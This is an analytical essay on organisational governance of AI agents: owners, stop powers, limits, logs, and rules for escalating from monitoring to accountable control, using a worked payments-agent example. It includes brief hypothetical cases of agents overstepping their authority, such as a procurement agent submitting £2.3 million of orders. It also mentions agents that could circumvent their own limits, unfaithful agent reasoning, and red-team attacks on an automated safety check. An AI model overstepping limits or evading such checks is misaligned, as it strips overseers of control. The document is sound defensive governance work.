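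A good record on small invoices also doesn't show that the agent can handle large ones. Thirty thousand correct payments averaging £2,000 are little evidence of how it would handle a £500,000 invoice from a new supplier. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who makes this distinction. He uses Claude Code's automated check for most work but goes back to verifying each action by hand when the agent can change live systems.

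Earned autonomy and drift can therefore produce the same settings. The difference is whether somebody with authority decided on those settings, using evidence from comparable work, and can reverse the decision. Anthropic changed its default in August after a series of tests. In one, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the automated check, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The share of Apollo's attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The evidence came from the vendor, and customers still had to judge whether it applied to their own work, but they could examine the decision. A user who had gradually added broad allow-rules to avoid annoying requests might have seen just as few requests without anyone having decided to give the system that much autonomy.

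At the payments company, a large audited sample might show that flags on small invoices from long-standing suppliers with unchanged bank details almost never turn out to be wrong. The head of payments could then reasonably stop sending those flags to the clerk and record why. If they made up half of the 400 flags, checking the other half would still take 20 hours a day, so she would also need three clerks.

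## What accountable control consists of

Suppose the payments company escalates its agent to accountable control and makes the head of payments its accountable owner. She accepts in writing the powers the agent holds. The IT department gives her control of its settings and a way to suspend it, and the payment software enforces limits that she chose. The agent still runs the same model and gets 0.5% of its payments wrong, the same clerk checks its flags, and the company owes its suppliers what it owed them before. But if the agent pays a £2,000 invoice twice, the auditors now know whom to ask, and she has the records to answer them.

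Most of the work of accountable control comes before Monday. Loop divides this work into eight parts: ownership, authority, limits, escalation, evidence, monitoring, review and liability. "Escalation" here means hand-over. "Review" means re-examining the whole system on a schedule, so "periodic review" is a clearer name.

### An owner who can stop the agent

The framework calls for one named person, listed with a deputy in a register, who can suspend the agent without waiting for a committee. In Loop's hypothetical example, an agent sends 400 clients the wrong legal deadline. Investigators find that the "AI working group" owned the agent, but no individual can explain the agent's authority or has the standing to switch it off.

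*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that stopping is an institutional practice, so a power to stop involves more than a button. Somebody also has to settle what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. Perez uses the case of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Anyone could have pressed the marked button beside the escalator, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it.

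Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to be stopped, while cases of economic harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to stop the system. A collection of harmful incidents leaves out most systems that somebody stopped in time, so the 80% does not measure how often stops work.

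At the payments company, a mistaken stop does little harm, since an hour's pause delays about 57 payments. The clerk should therefore be free to stop the agent on suspicion, but only the head of payments should restart it, after checking what it paid while it was faulty. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Switching off the agent would not cancel flagged payments already in their one-hour wait in the payment software, so the stop has to freeze those too. The *HAL Audit Checklist*, which turns the eight parts into 24 checks, includes a check on whether anyone has tested the kill switch.

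### Parts that prevent harm

Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight helps sort the other seven parts. Authority and limits are control because they apply before the agent acts.

Authority is the list of what the agent may do. Loop recommends that the list name specific actions, maximum values and permitted counterparties, and record who approved each one. The software that connects the agent to other systems should block anything not on the list. The procurement agent failed this requirement because it was supposed to draft orders but could also submit £2.3 million of them.

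Limits are the things the agent must never do and the conditions that make it stop, however confident it is. In another invented case, a debt-collection agent may contact customers, but nobody has capped how often. A fault in its logic makes it email one vulnerable customer 71 times in a day, and each email is within its authority. Authority and limits overlap in places. The *HAL Audit Checklist* puts caps on value and volume under authority, while Loop also lists volume caps under limits. The overlap hardly matters to the payments company, because the same software can enforce both.

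Handing a case over to a person prevents harm if the agent waits for the person's answer before acting. The owner sets the triggers, such as low confidence or an unfamiliar kind of case, and names who will respond and how quickly. Loop describes a triage agent that has no way to hand cases over, so it puts a new type of legal matter in the nearest category and causes a missed deadline. But a trigger based on the agent's own confidence won't fire when the agent is confident and wrong, so hand-over cannot replace limits.

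Monitoring prevents a loss only if it can pause the agent or hold the action in time. Otherwise it limits how long a fault lasts. In Loop's example, a classification agent slowly gets worse as the format of its inputs changes. Nobody monitors its accuracy, and by the next quarterly check the staff have three months of cases to redo.

### Parts that explain harm or assign its cost

Evidence is a record that lets someone reconstruct a decision. Loop calls for a log of the inputs, the model version, the agent's reasoning, the authority it relied on and any human involvement, which nobody can edit without detection. In its example, a customer complains of bias six months after an agent refused them a loan, but the lender has kept the result and not the inputs. IMDA cautions that the agent's reasoning may not be a faithful account of why it acted, so an auditor should check it against the invoice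 and the rules in force at the time.

A periodic review checks whether the original reasons for the agent's powers still apply. Loop describes a hypothetical agent that receives broad authority during a backlog and keeps it for two years after the backlog has gone. Liability, described in earlier sections, concerns which actions create obligations, what the vendor's contract and the insurance cover, and what the company must disclose. Neither part would stop today's £2,000 error, but a periodic review might prevent one next month by narrowing the agent's powers.

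The total score on the *HAL Audit Checklist* can hide this difference. Each part earns up to five points, and a system with at least 32 out of 40 is rated "Accountable", the top band. A system with full marks on six parts and one point each for authority and limits would reach 32, even though its owner could explain every loss in detail but prevent few of them. A minimum score for each part would fix this.

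### Dividing the work along the supply chain

An agent usually depends on several companies. Version 1.5 of the framework from Singapore's IMDA lists the model developer, the platform and tool providers, the agent's builder, the organisation that deploys it, and the end users. It holds deploying organisations and the people who oversee the agents accountable for the agents' actions, and advises them to set out the other parties' duties in contracts. If a vendor will not provide logs of the agent's tool use or narrowly limited access keys, IMDA suggests choosing another product or giving the agent less to do. The payments company would also want its contract to require notice of any update that affects duplicate detection.

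The framework also divides work within the organisation. PwC Singapore, one of its case studies, uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the job suits the agents and stays accountable for their responsible use. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the application, and specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. This arrangement has something close to an accountable owner, with the work shared among several people.

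IMDA asks for less than Loop does on identity. It wants every agent to have a unique identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Under that rule, the "AI working group" could count as the responsible party for the agent that misinformed 400 clients. Accountable control requires the chain of responsibility to end with a person. IMDA also has a stricter and useful rule that nobody should give an agent more access than they have themselves. If the clerk cannot change suppliers' bank details, an agent working for the clerk should not be able to either.

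### Where a person still approves

IMDA recommends human approval at checkpoints and suggests four kinds: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as a delivery route twice the typical length), and cases that users choose. Approval requests should be short and state the risk. The person should be able to edit a complicated plan as well as accept or reject it, and for a high-risk action the organisation can require a written reason.

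The Chinese technology company Tencent applies several of these ideas in CodeBuddy, its coding agent. By default, the agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the agent must ask again. These rules affect how much a single approval permits, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents deployed agents, records whether an approval covers later actions and whether the user can revoke it.

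Mitchell and colleagues add that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". If the payments agent reports that a supplier has confirmed its new bank details, a clerk who reads only that report has not verified them. The clerk could check independently by phoning the supplier on the number already on file.

Organisations also have to audit their reviewers. Besides override rates and response times, IMDA suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. This is a reasonable way to choose whose work to examine, but if most of a team approves everything, it will single out the one careful reviewer.

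### Rules before, during and after the work

Baum and colleagues argue that the owner of an AI agent has to spell out what an employee would absorb on the job. A manager who delegates to an employee relies on a shared understanding of how the organisation works, and can ask whether the employee understands why a task matters. Neither is reliable with an AI agent. The owner's written guidance, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions for handing a case to a person. They present this as a way to put meaningful human control into practice.

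After each run, the owner compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. For example, the research-group head's secretary agent declines many meetings over a week, each for a good reason. But students tend to ask at short notice, so the agent declines their requests most often. She would have rejected that pattern if she had seen it, but she had never written down that students should have priority.

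The payments agent could treat small suppliers in the same way. Suppose it hands over invoices with unusual layouts, and most of them come from sole traders. Each hand-over is sensible, but a self-employed plumber waits longer for her money than a large firm does. The clerk, who sees one invoice at a time, would probably miss the difference. The head of payments could see it in a monthly list of delays by type of supplier.

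Baum and colleagues identify four ways for the arrangement to fail, which also help to settle who must answer:

- Specification fails if the owner leaves out something important, such as the finance department's decision to stop paying a supplier.
- Translation fails if she writes the rule but the vendor's product cannot put it into a form the agent can follow.
- Compliance fails if the rule is in place and the agent pays the supplier anyway.
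- Inspection fails if the log shows those payments and nobody compares them with the rules.

The owner is responsible for writing a careful specification and reading the records. The vendor is responsible for translating the specification correctly, complying with it, and keeping logs that people can read.

Fieldwork suggests that people find it hard to control agents in advance. The software developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set boundaries before delegating work but still felt they had little control. One reason was that they relied mainly on prompts, although experienced developers thought custom instructions did more for quality. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents can follow a full normative agenda, and conclude that organisations should defer high-risk uses that depend on one. That conclusion applies less strongly to the payments agent, because ordinary software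 can enforce most of what it needs, than to the secretary agent, which often has to weigh confidentiality against courtesy in emails.

### Answering for harm without fault

Suppose a fraudster takes over a supplier's phone line as well as its email. The clerk calls the number on file, and the fraudster confirms the false bank details. The head of payments had set a sensible rule, the clerk followed it, and neither had reason to expect this. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for the loss, because what they call strict moral answerability does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence. The argument has four steps:

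1. Her role obliges her to guard against a type of harm, in this case payments to the wrong account.
2. The role also gives her the chance to take precautions beforehand.
3. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against that harm.
4. Others can therefore fairly ask her to account for it, even if she could not have foreseen this instance.

The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to those reasons in the situation itself. The head of payments had no such opportunity. Maximilian Kiener, whose earlier work Baum and colleagues build on, replies that an opportunity to take precautions is enough.

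The head of payments may show that the rule was adequate, or admit a gap that she could not reasonably have known about. She can be blamed only if she can do neither.

The argument is convincing for an owner who had real choices. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's policies may restrict what the owner can write into the rules. If the finance director had refused to pay for phone checks, the head of payments should be able to say so, and the director should answer for the refusal.

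### The payments agent, rebuilt

With 400 payments a day and one clerk, the company could set up accountable control as follows:

1. The head of payments owns the agent and has a deputy.
2. The agent may read invoices and pay approved suppliers. The software refuses everything else, including changes to bank details.
3. The agent may pay £1 million a day in total and £20,000 a day to any one supplier. Anything above the second figure waits for the head of payments.
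4. If a supplier's bank details have changed since its last payment, the software holds the payment until the clerk has phoned the supplier on the old number.
5. A log that the agent cannot edit records each invoice, the model version, the rule that allowed the payment and anything the clerk did.
6. The clerk or the head of payments can stop the agent and freeze held payments, but only she can restart it.

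The agent's flagged payments still wait an hour, and the software rejects any that the clerk has not checked by then. If four payments a day involve new bank details and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls add an hour to the four hours the clerk already spends on flags. That leaves two of the seven hours free.

The hold works even when the agent detects nothing suspicious. If a fraudster persuades someone in purchasing to enter false bank details for a regular supplier, the old arrangement would have sent the money within seconds. Now the software flags the change, and the clerk's call will usually expose the fraud. If it doesn't, the supplier cap limits the loss to £20,000 on the first day.

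A duplicate invoice with a new number could still get through. If the clerk misses one flagged error in ten, as assumed earlier, and the agent flags only one of its two daily errors, about £2,200 a day will still be paid in error. The head of payments has to explain why that is acceptable or pay for a better search for duplicates.

### Matching the parts to the signals

Loop lists the signals for escalation separately from the eight parts. The table pairs the signals with the parts that could have changed the outcome and those that would help afterwards. Ownership belongs in every row because someone has to set up the other parts, but the table includes it only where a missing owner is the problem.

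| Signal | Parts that can prevent harm | Parts that help afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions before anyone can intervene | Authority, limits, hand-over that holds the action | Evidence |
| Nobody answers between interventions | Ownership | Evidence, periodic review |
| Actions that reach outsiders | Authority, limits on value and recipients | Evidence, liability |
| Nominal monitoring | Monitoring that can pause the agent, limits that do not rely on people noticing | Periodic review |
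| Volume or autonomy beyond the original design | Limits on volume, monitoring for drift | Periodic review |
| Serious legal, regulatory or client impact | Authority, limits, hand-over | Evidence, liability |

Limits appear in five of the six rows, and liability appears only in rows where other people may have a claim. A company with little time should start with limits.

### Whether approval comes back

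With the rebuilt agent, people again approve some payments, which is the work the company bought the agent to avoid. McDonough argues that requiring approval of every action loses the capability that justified the system. But IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, and approving all 400 payments would again take almost six clerks.

The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests, because Loop also requires human approval for regulatory filings and some external communications. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) treats different modes of oversight as complementary parts of one system. In its account of critical infrastructure, a power grid can balance its load automatically within milliseconds, while a person must approve high-consequence steps in restoring service. During a crisis, people set the goals and safety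 limits within which the AI works.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working example, a system for running scientific computing with AI agents. The agents read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but they need confirmation to submit a workflow or make riskier changes elsewhere. The system's developers have not moved any kind of action to its loosest setting, which lets agents act without confirmation.

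Rules set in advance can still leave most decisions to be made while the system is running. In Yan's study of people supervising a simulated assistant, a third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve or reject each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the run. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went through, participants approved 133 during the run, and only 15 went through because of an "allow" rule.

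These were members of the public making quick choices for an imaginary day. An accountable owner has error figures and more time, so the result is weak evidence of how good her rules would be. It does show that a rule to ask a person postpones the decision and does not limit anything by itself. Yan's participants saw fewer requests than those who approved everything (10.9 on average instead of 18), but they did not reliably save time once the time spent setting rules was included.

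The owner should therefore use "never" wherever she already knows the answer, and save "ask" for cases where the person can learn something new before deciding, such as by phoning about changed bank details. If two payments a day exceed the supplier cap and none of the categories overlap, people would decide on 46 of the 400 daily payments (40 flags, four changes of bank details and two large sums). The head of payments can defend or change each category.

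### One owner and 200 agents

McDonough expects organisations to govern many agents as a portfolio, with a register that lists each one's owner, authority, risk level and next review date. But if the register names one person as the owner of 200 agents, it may give only an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues accept that the agendas and inspection records in their own approach can also turn into "oversight theatre". They argue that requiring reasons and readable records makes such theatre easier to recognise, but they do not claim to prevent it.

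The arithmetic supports the sceptic. Inspecting each of 200 agents for an hour a month would take the head of payments 200 hours, but a month of seven-hour days has only about 147. Inspecting each agent for 15 minutes would take about a third of her time and would probably miss the kind of slow pattern that harmed the students.

In management theory, the span of control is the number of people one manager can direct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already act too fast and too often for the legally responsible human's span of control, and that the problem becomes acute when a few people answer for many agents. Greater autonomy can make this worse by shortening the time available to intervene and increasing how much each person has to supervise, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). *Intelligent AI Delegation*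 (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. That number will vary with the task and with how much the organisation values reliability over cost.

Adding agents to watch other agents helps only partly. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the watchers face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem does not prevent it.

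The strength of the objection depends on how much the agents differ. If all 200 are copies of the payments agent with the same permissions, the head of payments has one set of rules to understand, and she can inspect a sample of payments from the whole group. She also needs a limit on their combined spending, because 200 agents each capped at £1 million a day could pay out £200 million in a day. If the agents do 200 different jobs, she cannot know how each one tends to fail, so the company has to divide them among owners who can.

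The conditions for holding someone fairly accountable for a system still apply to every agent on the register. If the head of payments cannot say what an agent does or how it usually fails, the company should find another owner for it or switch it off.

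## How to combine the signals into a decision

None of McDonough's six signals justifies escalation in every case, so an organisation needs a rule for combining them.

### Three rules and two agents that divide them

The simplest rule is to escalate if any signal is present. Another is to give each signal points and escalate when the total reaches a set level. A third is to first ask yes-or-no questions, called gates, that can each settle the decision alone, and to compare the downsides of escalating and not escalating only if no gate applies.

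Under all three rules, the payments company would escalate its original agent, which makes final payments to outsiders within seconds, has no owner and loses £4,000 a day. The rules give different results for two other agents the company might run. One emails suppliers to confirm their payments. The other, a treasury agent, moves cash between the company's own bank accounts once a day, but its bank access would let it send the whole £20 million balance anywhere. In both cases staff read the alerts, a manager answers for the results, and the volume is as planned. Each agent shows two signals. Both take irreversible actions, but the emails also reach outsiders, while the transfers could do serious damage.

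| Rule | Email agent | Treasury agent |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signal | Escalate | Escalate |
| One point per signal, escalate at three | Keep monitoring | Keep monitoring |
| Gates, then costs | Keep monitoring | Escalate |

The first rule would subject the email agent to holds and reviews, even though its mistakes might cost only £20 a day to fix. The points system scores a misdirected email and the loss of all the company's cash as equally serious. The company could give serious damage three points, which would move the treasury agent to accountable control. But a signal that can decide the outcome alone is a gate, and labelling it as a gate would be clearer than giving it points.

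The third rule is the best of the three. It still uses the other signals as inputs to its cost comparison. Irreversibility and contact with outsiders affect the loss per error, nominal monitoring lowers the share of losses that monitoring prevents, and growth raises the number of actions. The signal that nobody answers for the agent can't be included in this calculation, so the company should settle who answers for the agent even if it stays under monitoring.

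### What belongs in a gate

A legal duty belongs in a gate because the company may not trade it against savings. The gate requires only what the law requires, which may be less than accountable control. For example, the EU AI Act's oversight duties call for competent overseers, while the British regime for senior bankers calls for a named manager. Breaking a contract usually means paying damages, so a contractual promise can go into the cost comparison unless the damages would threaten the business.

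Catastrophic and irreparable losses need a gate because averaging can make them look small. Suppose the treasury agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of losing the £20 million. The average loss is £200 a day, too little to justify spending £600 a day on extra control. But over ten years of 250 working days, the company runs a 2.5% risk of bankruptcy, after which it could not recover the loss. A death is also irreparable, no matter how well the system performs on other days.

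The probability is also hard to estimate. Ten years without a disaster would show only that the daily chance is probably below about 1 in 830, so the average loss could be anywhere up to £24,000 a day. A cost comparison based on that range could support either decision.

The gate is more useful if it tests whether an agent could cause a catastrophe with its current permissions, because testing whether a catastrophe is conceivable would catch every agent. The treasury agent could cause one now, but not if someone with authority restricts it to the company's own accounts and the bank's software enforces the restriction.

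### The cost comparison

If no gate applies, the company should escalate when

(extra share of losses prevented) × (actions per day) × (error rate) × (loss per error) > added daily cost

Assume that monitoring prevents 10% of the payments agent's losses, because the clerk can pause the agent when an error repeats. Assume that accountable control prevents 70%. The company could reach that figure if one of the day's two wrong payments is flagged and held, the clerk catches nine such errors in ten, and an automatic search for duplicates catches half of the errors that the agent does not flag. The added cost is £600 a day, which covers the owner's time, the software and the delays to suppliers. The daily saving is then

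0.60 × 400 × 0.005 × £2,000 = £2,400

The saving is four times the cost, so the company should escalate. Each payment adds £6 to the saving, so escalation breaks even at 100 payments a day.

| Assumption changed | Extra share prevented | Daily saving | Break-even payments per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 points | £2,400 | 100 |
| No duplicate search | 35 points | £1,400 | 171 |
| Suppliers return half the money | 60 points | £1,200 | 200 |
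| Error rate of 0.1% | 60 points | £480 | 500 |
| Average invoice of £200 | 60 points | £240 | 1,000 |
| No duplicate search, and a clerk who catches 13.6% of flagged errors | At most 6.8 points | £272 | 882 |
| A named owner and no other change | 0 | £0 | None |

The last two rows show that the gain comes from holds and limits that work, not from the owner's name.

The company needs only a rough estimate of the extra share of losses that accountable control would prevent compared with monitoring. At 400 payments a day, escalation is worth its cost if that extra share is at least 15 percentage points. A month's trial of the hold would probably show whether it is.

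The break-even figures assume that control costs £600 at any volume, but checking and delays usually cost more as volume grows. If £200 of the cost is fixed and the rest is £1 per payment, the break-even point falls to 40 payments a day. If the per-payment cost is more than £6, control costs more than it saves at any volume.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a related formula for handing individual decisions to people. It adds the cost of the decisions people make to a penalty for each wrong decision the agent makes alone. The formula includes no penalty for people's mistakes, so it overstates the benefit of handing decisions over. The company's rule avoids this problem if it measures the share of losses that people prevent.

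### Published scores and where their cut-offs come from

Most published schemes rate features of an AI system and assign a form of oversight based on the ratings. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rate tasks high, medium or low on four features. Two of these resemble McDonough's signals. One combines the length of a chain of actions with its irreversibility, and the other is how much accountability a decision carries. Accountability is high if a designated authority answers for the decision and either the consequences are serious or the law requires a formal signature.

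Li and colleagues match combinations of ratings to particular kinds of check instead of adding the ratings up, and one task can need several kinds. The payments agent would probably rate high for irreversibility and medium for accountability. That combination leads to automatic safeguards and checks before irreversible actions, much like the rebuilt agent's holds and caps. Li and colleagues call the ratings qualitative judgements, so two managers could reasonably rate the same agent differently.

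They also calculate how often to check a chain of dependent steps. If each step is right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps are all right with probability at least p^L. To keep this at or above a target t, the gap between checks can be at most

L = ln t / ln p, rounded down

If p is 95% and the target is 50%, someone must check the agent's work at least every 13 steps. These values are illustrative, and each organisation has to measure its own p. The formula is better suited to an agent whose steps build on one another than to one that pays unrelated invoices.

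Goujon (2026), a chief technology officer at IBM, proposes AAM/5C in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* as a model for running large companies' software with AI agents. For banks, it sorts agents' acts into four levels by risk and amount. Agents may perform reversible, low-stakes acts alone; people review intermediate acts afterwards; a person must approve acts above a threshold in advance; and agents may not perform some acts at all. Goujon leaves the thresholds to future work and says that none of the book's figures are measurements. The model also sends every irreversible act to a person, which would bring back all 400 daily approvals at the payments company.

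The closest published scheme to gates followed by a comparison is in *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. Automating a role must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The role must then score below 0.70 on each of four risks: lost know-how, lost resilience, regulatory exposure and lost trust. Finally, a weighted average of the four scores must be below 0.60. A role that scores 0.65 on every risk passes each gate but fails the average, so the scheme catches moderate risks that add up.

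The laboratory's staff set these cut-offs by consensus. They are comparing the scheme with past automation decisions but have no results yet. Raising the gate thresholds by 14% would leave the outcome unchanged in at least three of their four worked examples. Those outcomes are therefore stable under a change of this size, but they could still be wrong.

Invoice entry, one of the examples, passes easily with an average of 0.10, but that result might not carry over to an agent that pays invoices. Error impact enters the score through a component that makes up 30% of the know-how risk, so even the worst rating for it could not by itself make a task fail that gate. A company that wants to guard against a single ruinous payment would need to add its own gate.

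A related weakness of additive scores is that they can rate very different systems the same. Ivey Business School's *AI Governance Framework* calculates readiness as reversibility + stewardship + (1 − criticality), with each factor scored from 0 to 1. A highly critical, irreversible system with an excellent steward scores 1.0, as does a trivial, irreversible system with no steward. The framework also has override rules that can take precedence over the total.

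Loop's *HAL Score Assessment* covers the same eight parts of accountable control as the *HAL Audit Checklist*, and the more a system can do, the higher the score it needs. The assessment measures an organisation's readiness for accountable control, not its need for it. Regulatory filings still have to pass Loop's approval gates, even when the score is high.

### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

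The manager whose team benefits from an agent's speed knows the agent best but has a reason to rate it as safe. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), the head of the business line scores an agent's potential harm from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns. The payments company could have the head of payments supply the figures and the finance director approve the decision. Ivey Business School advises leaders to score a project separately before they compare answers, because a wide spread in their scores is a warning sign.

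The record should let an auditor repeat the decision. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues record the inputs, the scores and which version of the thresholds was in force. For the payments agent, one page would be enough to list the answers to the gates, the numbers in the cost comparison and their sources, the names of those who decided, any disagreement, and the events that would reopen the question. If the 70% is a guess, the page should label it as one.

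Every day the company puts off escalation, it forgoes a net £1,800, or £37,800 over a month of 21 working days. It should therefore restrict the agent before deliberating. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, lets any team member reduce an AI system's autonomy immediately, without formal approval. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) likewise requires a person's authorisation to increase autonomy each time, but not to reduce it.

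At the payments company, the clerk could switch on the one-hour hold as soon as a signal appeared. If a gate applied, the company would remove the dangerous permission the same day. The restriction should last until somebody decides, so that it doesn't lapse while a committee deliberates. Staff also need to be able to use this power without hurting their careers, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against performance targets that penalize people for overriding a system. The company should choose the temporary restrictions in advance, because a clerk who halts every payment on the day taxes are due may do more harm than the agent.

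### Returning to monitoring

A system can return to monitoring when no gate applies and the cost comparison favours monitoring by a clear margin. If the company returned the agent to monitoring at 99 payments a day and escalated it again at 101, small changes in volume would keep switching it back and forth. The company could instead wait until volume had stayed below 50 payments a day for three months.

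Accountable control can look unnecessary when it works. Suppose it prevents 90% of losses, so that the company still loses only £400 a day. If the company used that £400 in the cost rule, it would calculate a saving of 0.80 × £400, or £320, and drop a £600 control that actually saves £3,200. The company has to count the errors that the holds and limits caught as well as those that got through.

Published criteria for restoring autonomy rely on a record of good performance. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) allow the change only if people are correcting the agent less often than they were three periods earlier, the correction rate is below a fixed threshold, and a person authorises it. Taken literally, the first condition would hold back an agent that had never needed a correction, because its rate could not fall. They also recommend planting errors to confirm that reviewers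 are still checking. Their small pilot measured the quality of the system's answers, not whether agents promoted under these criteria stayed reliable.

*HAIF* requires three, five or eight work cycles without a critical error, depending on the level of autonomy. With two-week cycles, the longest period is 16 weeks. In that time the payments agent would make 32,000 payments, but the treasury agent would make only 80 transfers, too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 4%. A company should therefore count relevant actions rather than weeks. *HAIF* describes its thresholds as estimates that need testing.

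How long to wait after an incident also depends on whether errors cluster. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones in two archives of agent runs. They also trained a simulated supervisor that could take over a project and hand it back. As time passed without incident, the supervisor checked less and became more willing to hand the project back. On average, it did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout.

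The best balance between human and AI control was very sensitive to the fixed cost of human control. When that cost rose from 75% to 125% of its baseline, the human's share of the time fell from 76% to 14% in projects that began under AI control. These results come from a simulation that assumes checking reduces later errors, so they support waiting for a quiet period but not any particular length of time. In the model, human control means a person directs the work, so the model is a better guide to lifting a temporary hold than to removing an owner. The model doesn't cover critical incidents, which Yan and colleagues leave to an immediate override.

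The payments company should relax the most burdensome measures first. If held payments almost never turn out to be wrong, the hold may no longer justify the delays it causes. The spending cap can stay because it causes very little disruption on an ordinary day.

### Gaming the thresholds

A manager who wants to avoid escalation can work backwards from the break-even point. Reporting an error rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5% cuts the payments agent's saving to £480, below the £600 cost. Splitting it into five agents that each make 80 payments a day also cuts the saving to £480 per agent, which is below the cost if the manager charges the full £600 to each one.

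Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that an institution could use an adjustable scheme to justify decisions it had already made to save money. They require a signature and a date for every change to a threshold or weight, and argue that nobody could then present a change made to get a preferred outcome as a technical adjustment. This is too optimistic, because the person who signs may want the same outcome as the institution. People can also change the inputs instead of the thresholds or weights. Several inputs are judgements on a scale from 1 to 5, and nobody has yet measured how often two assessors agree on them.

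To make thresholds harder to manipulate, the people who supply the numbers should be separate from those who benefit from them. Auditors could estimate the error rate from a random sample of payments, and the company could apply the rule jointly to all agents that do the same work. Gates based on permissions are harder to manipulate, since anyone can check whether the treasury agent can pay an outside account. Without thresholds, a manager deciding case by case could reach the preferred answer even more easily.

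### When more human control slows the work or makes it less safe

*Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further. It argues that when a general-purpose AI system takes over someone's analysis, the organisation saves time only to the extent that it relaxes oversight, because real checking takes the time and expertise the system was supposed to free.

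This objection is strong against having people redo an agent's work, but weaker against limits that software enforces, because a cap on payments takes nobody's time until the agent reaches it. The cost rule also includes delays, so a control that slows useful work too much fails the comparison.

The safety objection has experimental support. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever was better alone, with losses on decisions and gains on creative tasks. When the AI was better than the people, adding people made the results worse; otherwise the combination did better. Li and colleagues, who cite the same review, add that the combinations outperformed people working alone.

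An organisation should therefore not assume that another human check prevents losses. The extra share in the cost rule can be negative if a clerk releases bad payments that software would have stopped, or rejects good ones. If tests show that the duplicate search finds duplicates better than the clerk does, the software should block them and the clerk should not be able to override it on a hunch. The clerk can still phone suppliers about changed bank details.

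### Systems that should not run under any owner

Some critics reject the choice between monitoring and accountable control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues argue that risks to people grow as they hand a system more control. They would rule out agents that can write and run their own code without constraints set in advance. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

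The payments agent is not fully autonomous in this sense. The danger also depends on more than autonomy. Knight Capital's software had very little autonomy and still lost more than $460 million, while a highly autonomous agent in a sealed test environment may harm nobody. The argument is strongest for agents that could rewrite or get around their own limits. Naming an owner would not make such an agent acceptable to run, because she would answer for something she could not control.

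Some published schemes also rule out certain uses. Goujon prohibits agents from performing some acts, and *HAIF* bars AI from high-consequence work that people cannot readily verify. A company should likewise keep an agent switched off if the law prohibits its use, if nobody can fairly be held accountable for it, or if no enforceable limit would keep the worst loss it could cause to a tolerable level.

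An agent can also be too expensive to use at all, which the escalation rule would not reveal because it only compares two ways of running the agent. Under accountable control, the payments agent still loses £1,200 a day and the control costs £600, for a total of £1,800 before the software fee and the clerk's wages. Processing all 400 invoices by hand, at six minutes each and £25 an hour, would cost £1,000 a day. The company would therefore do better without the agent unless staff mistakes cost more than £800 a day, which is equivalent to about one wrong payment in 1,000.
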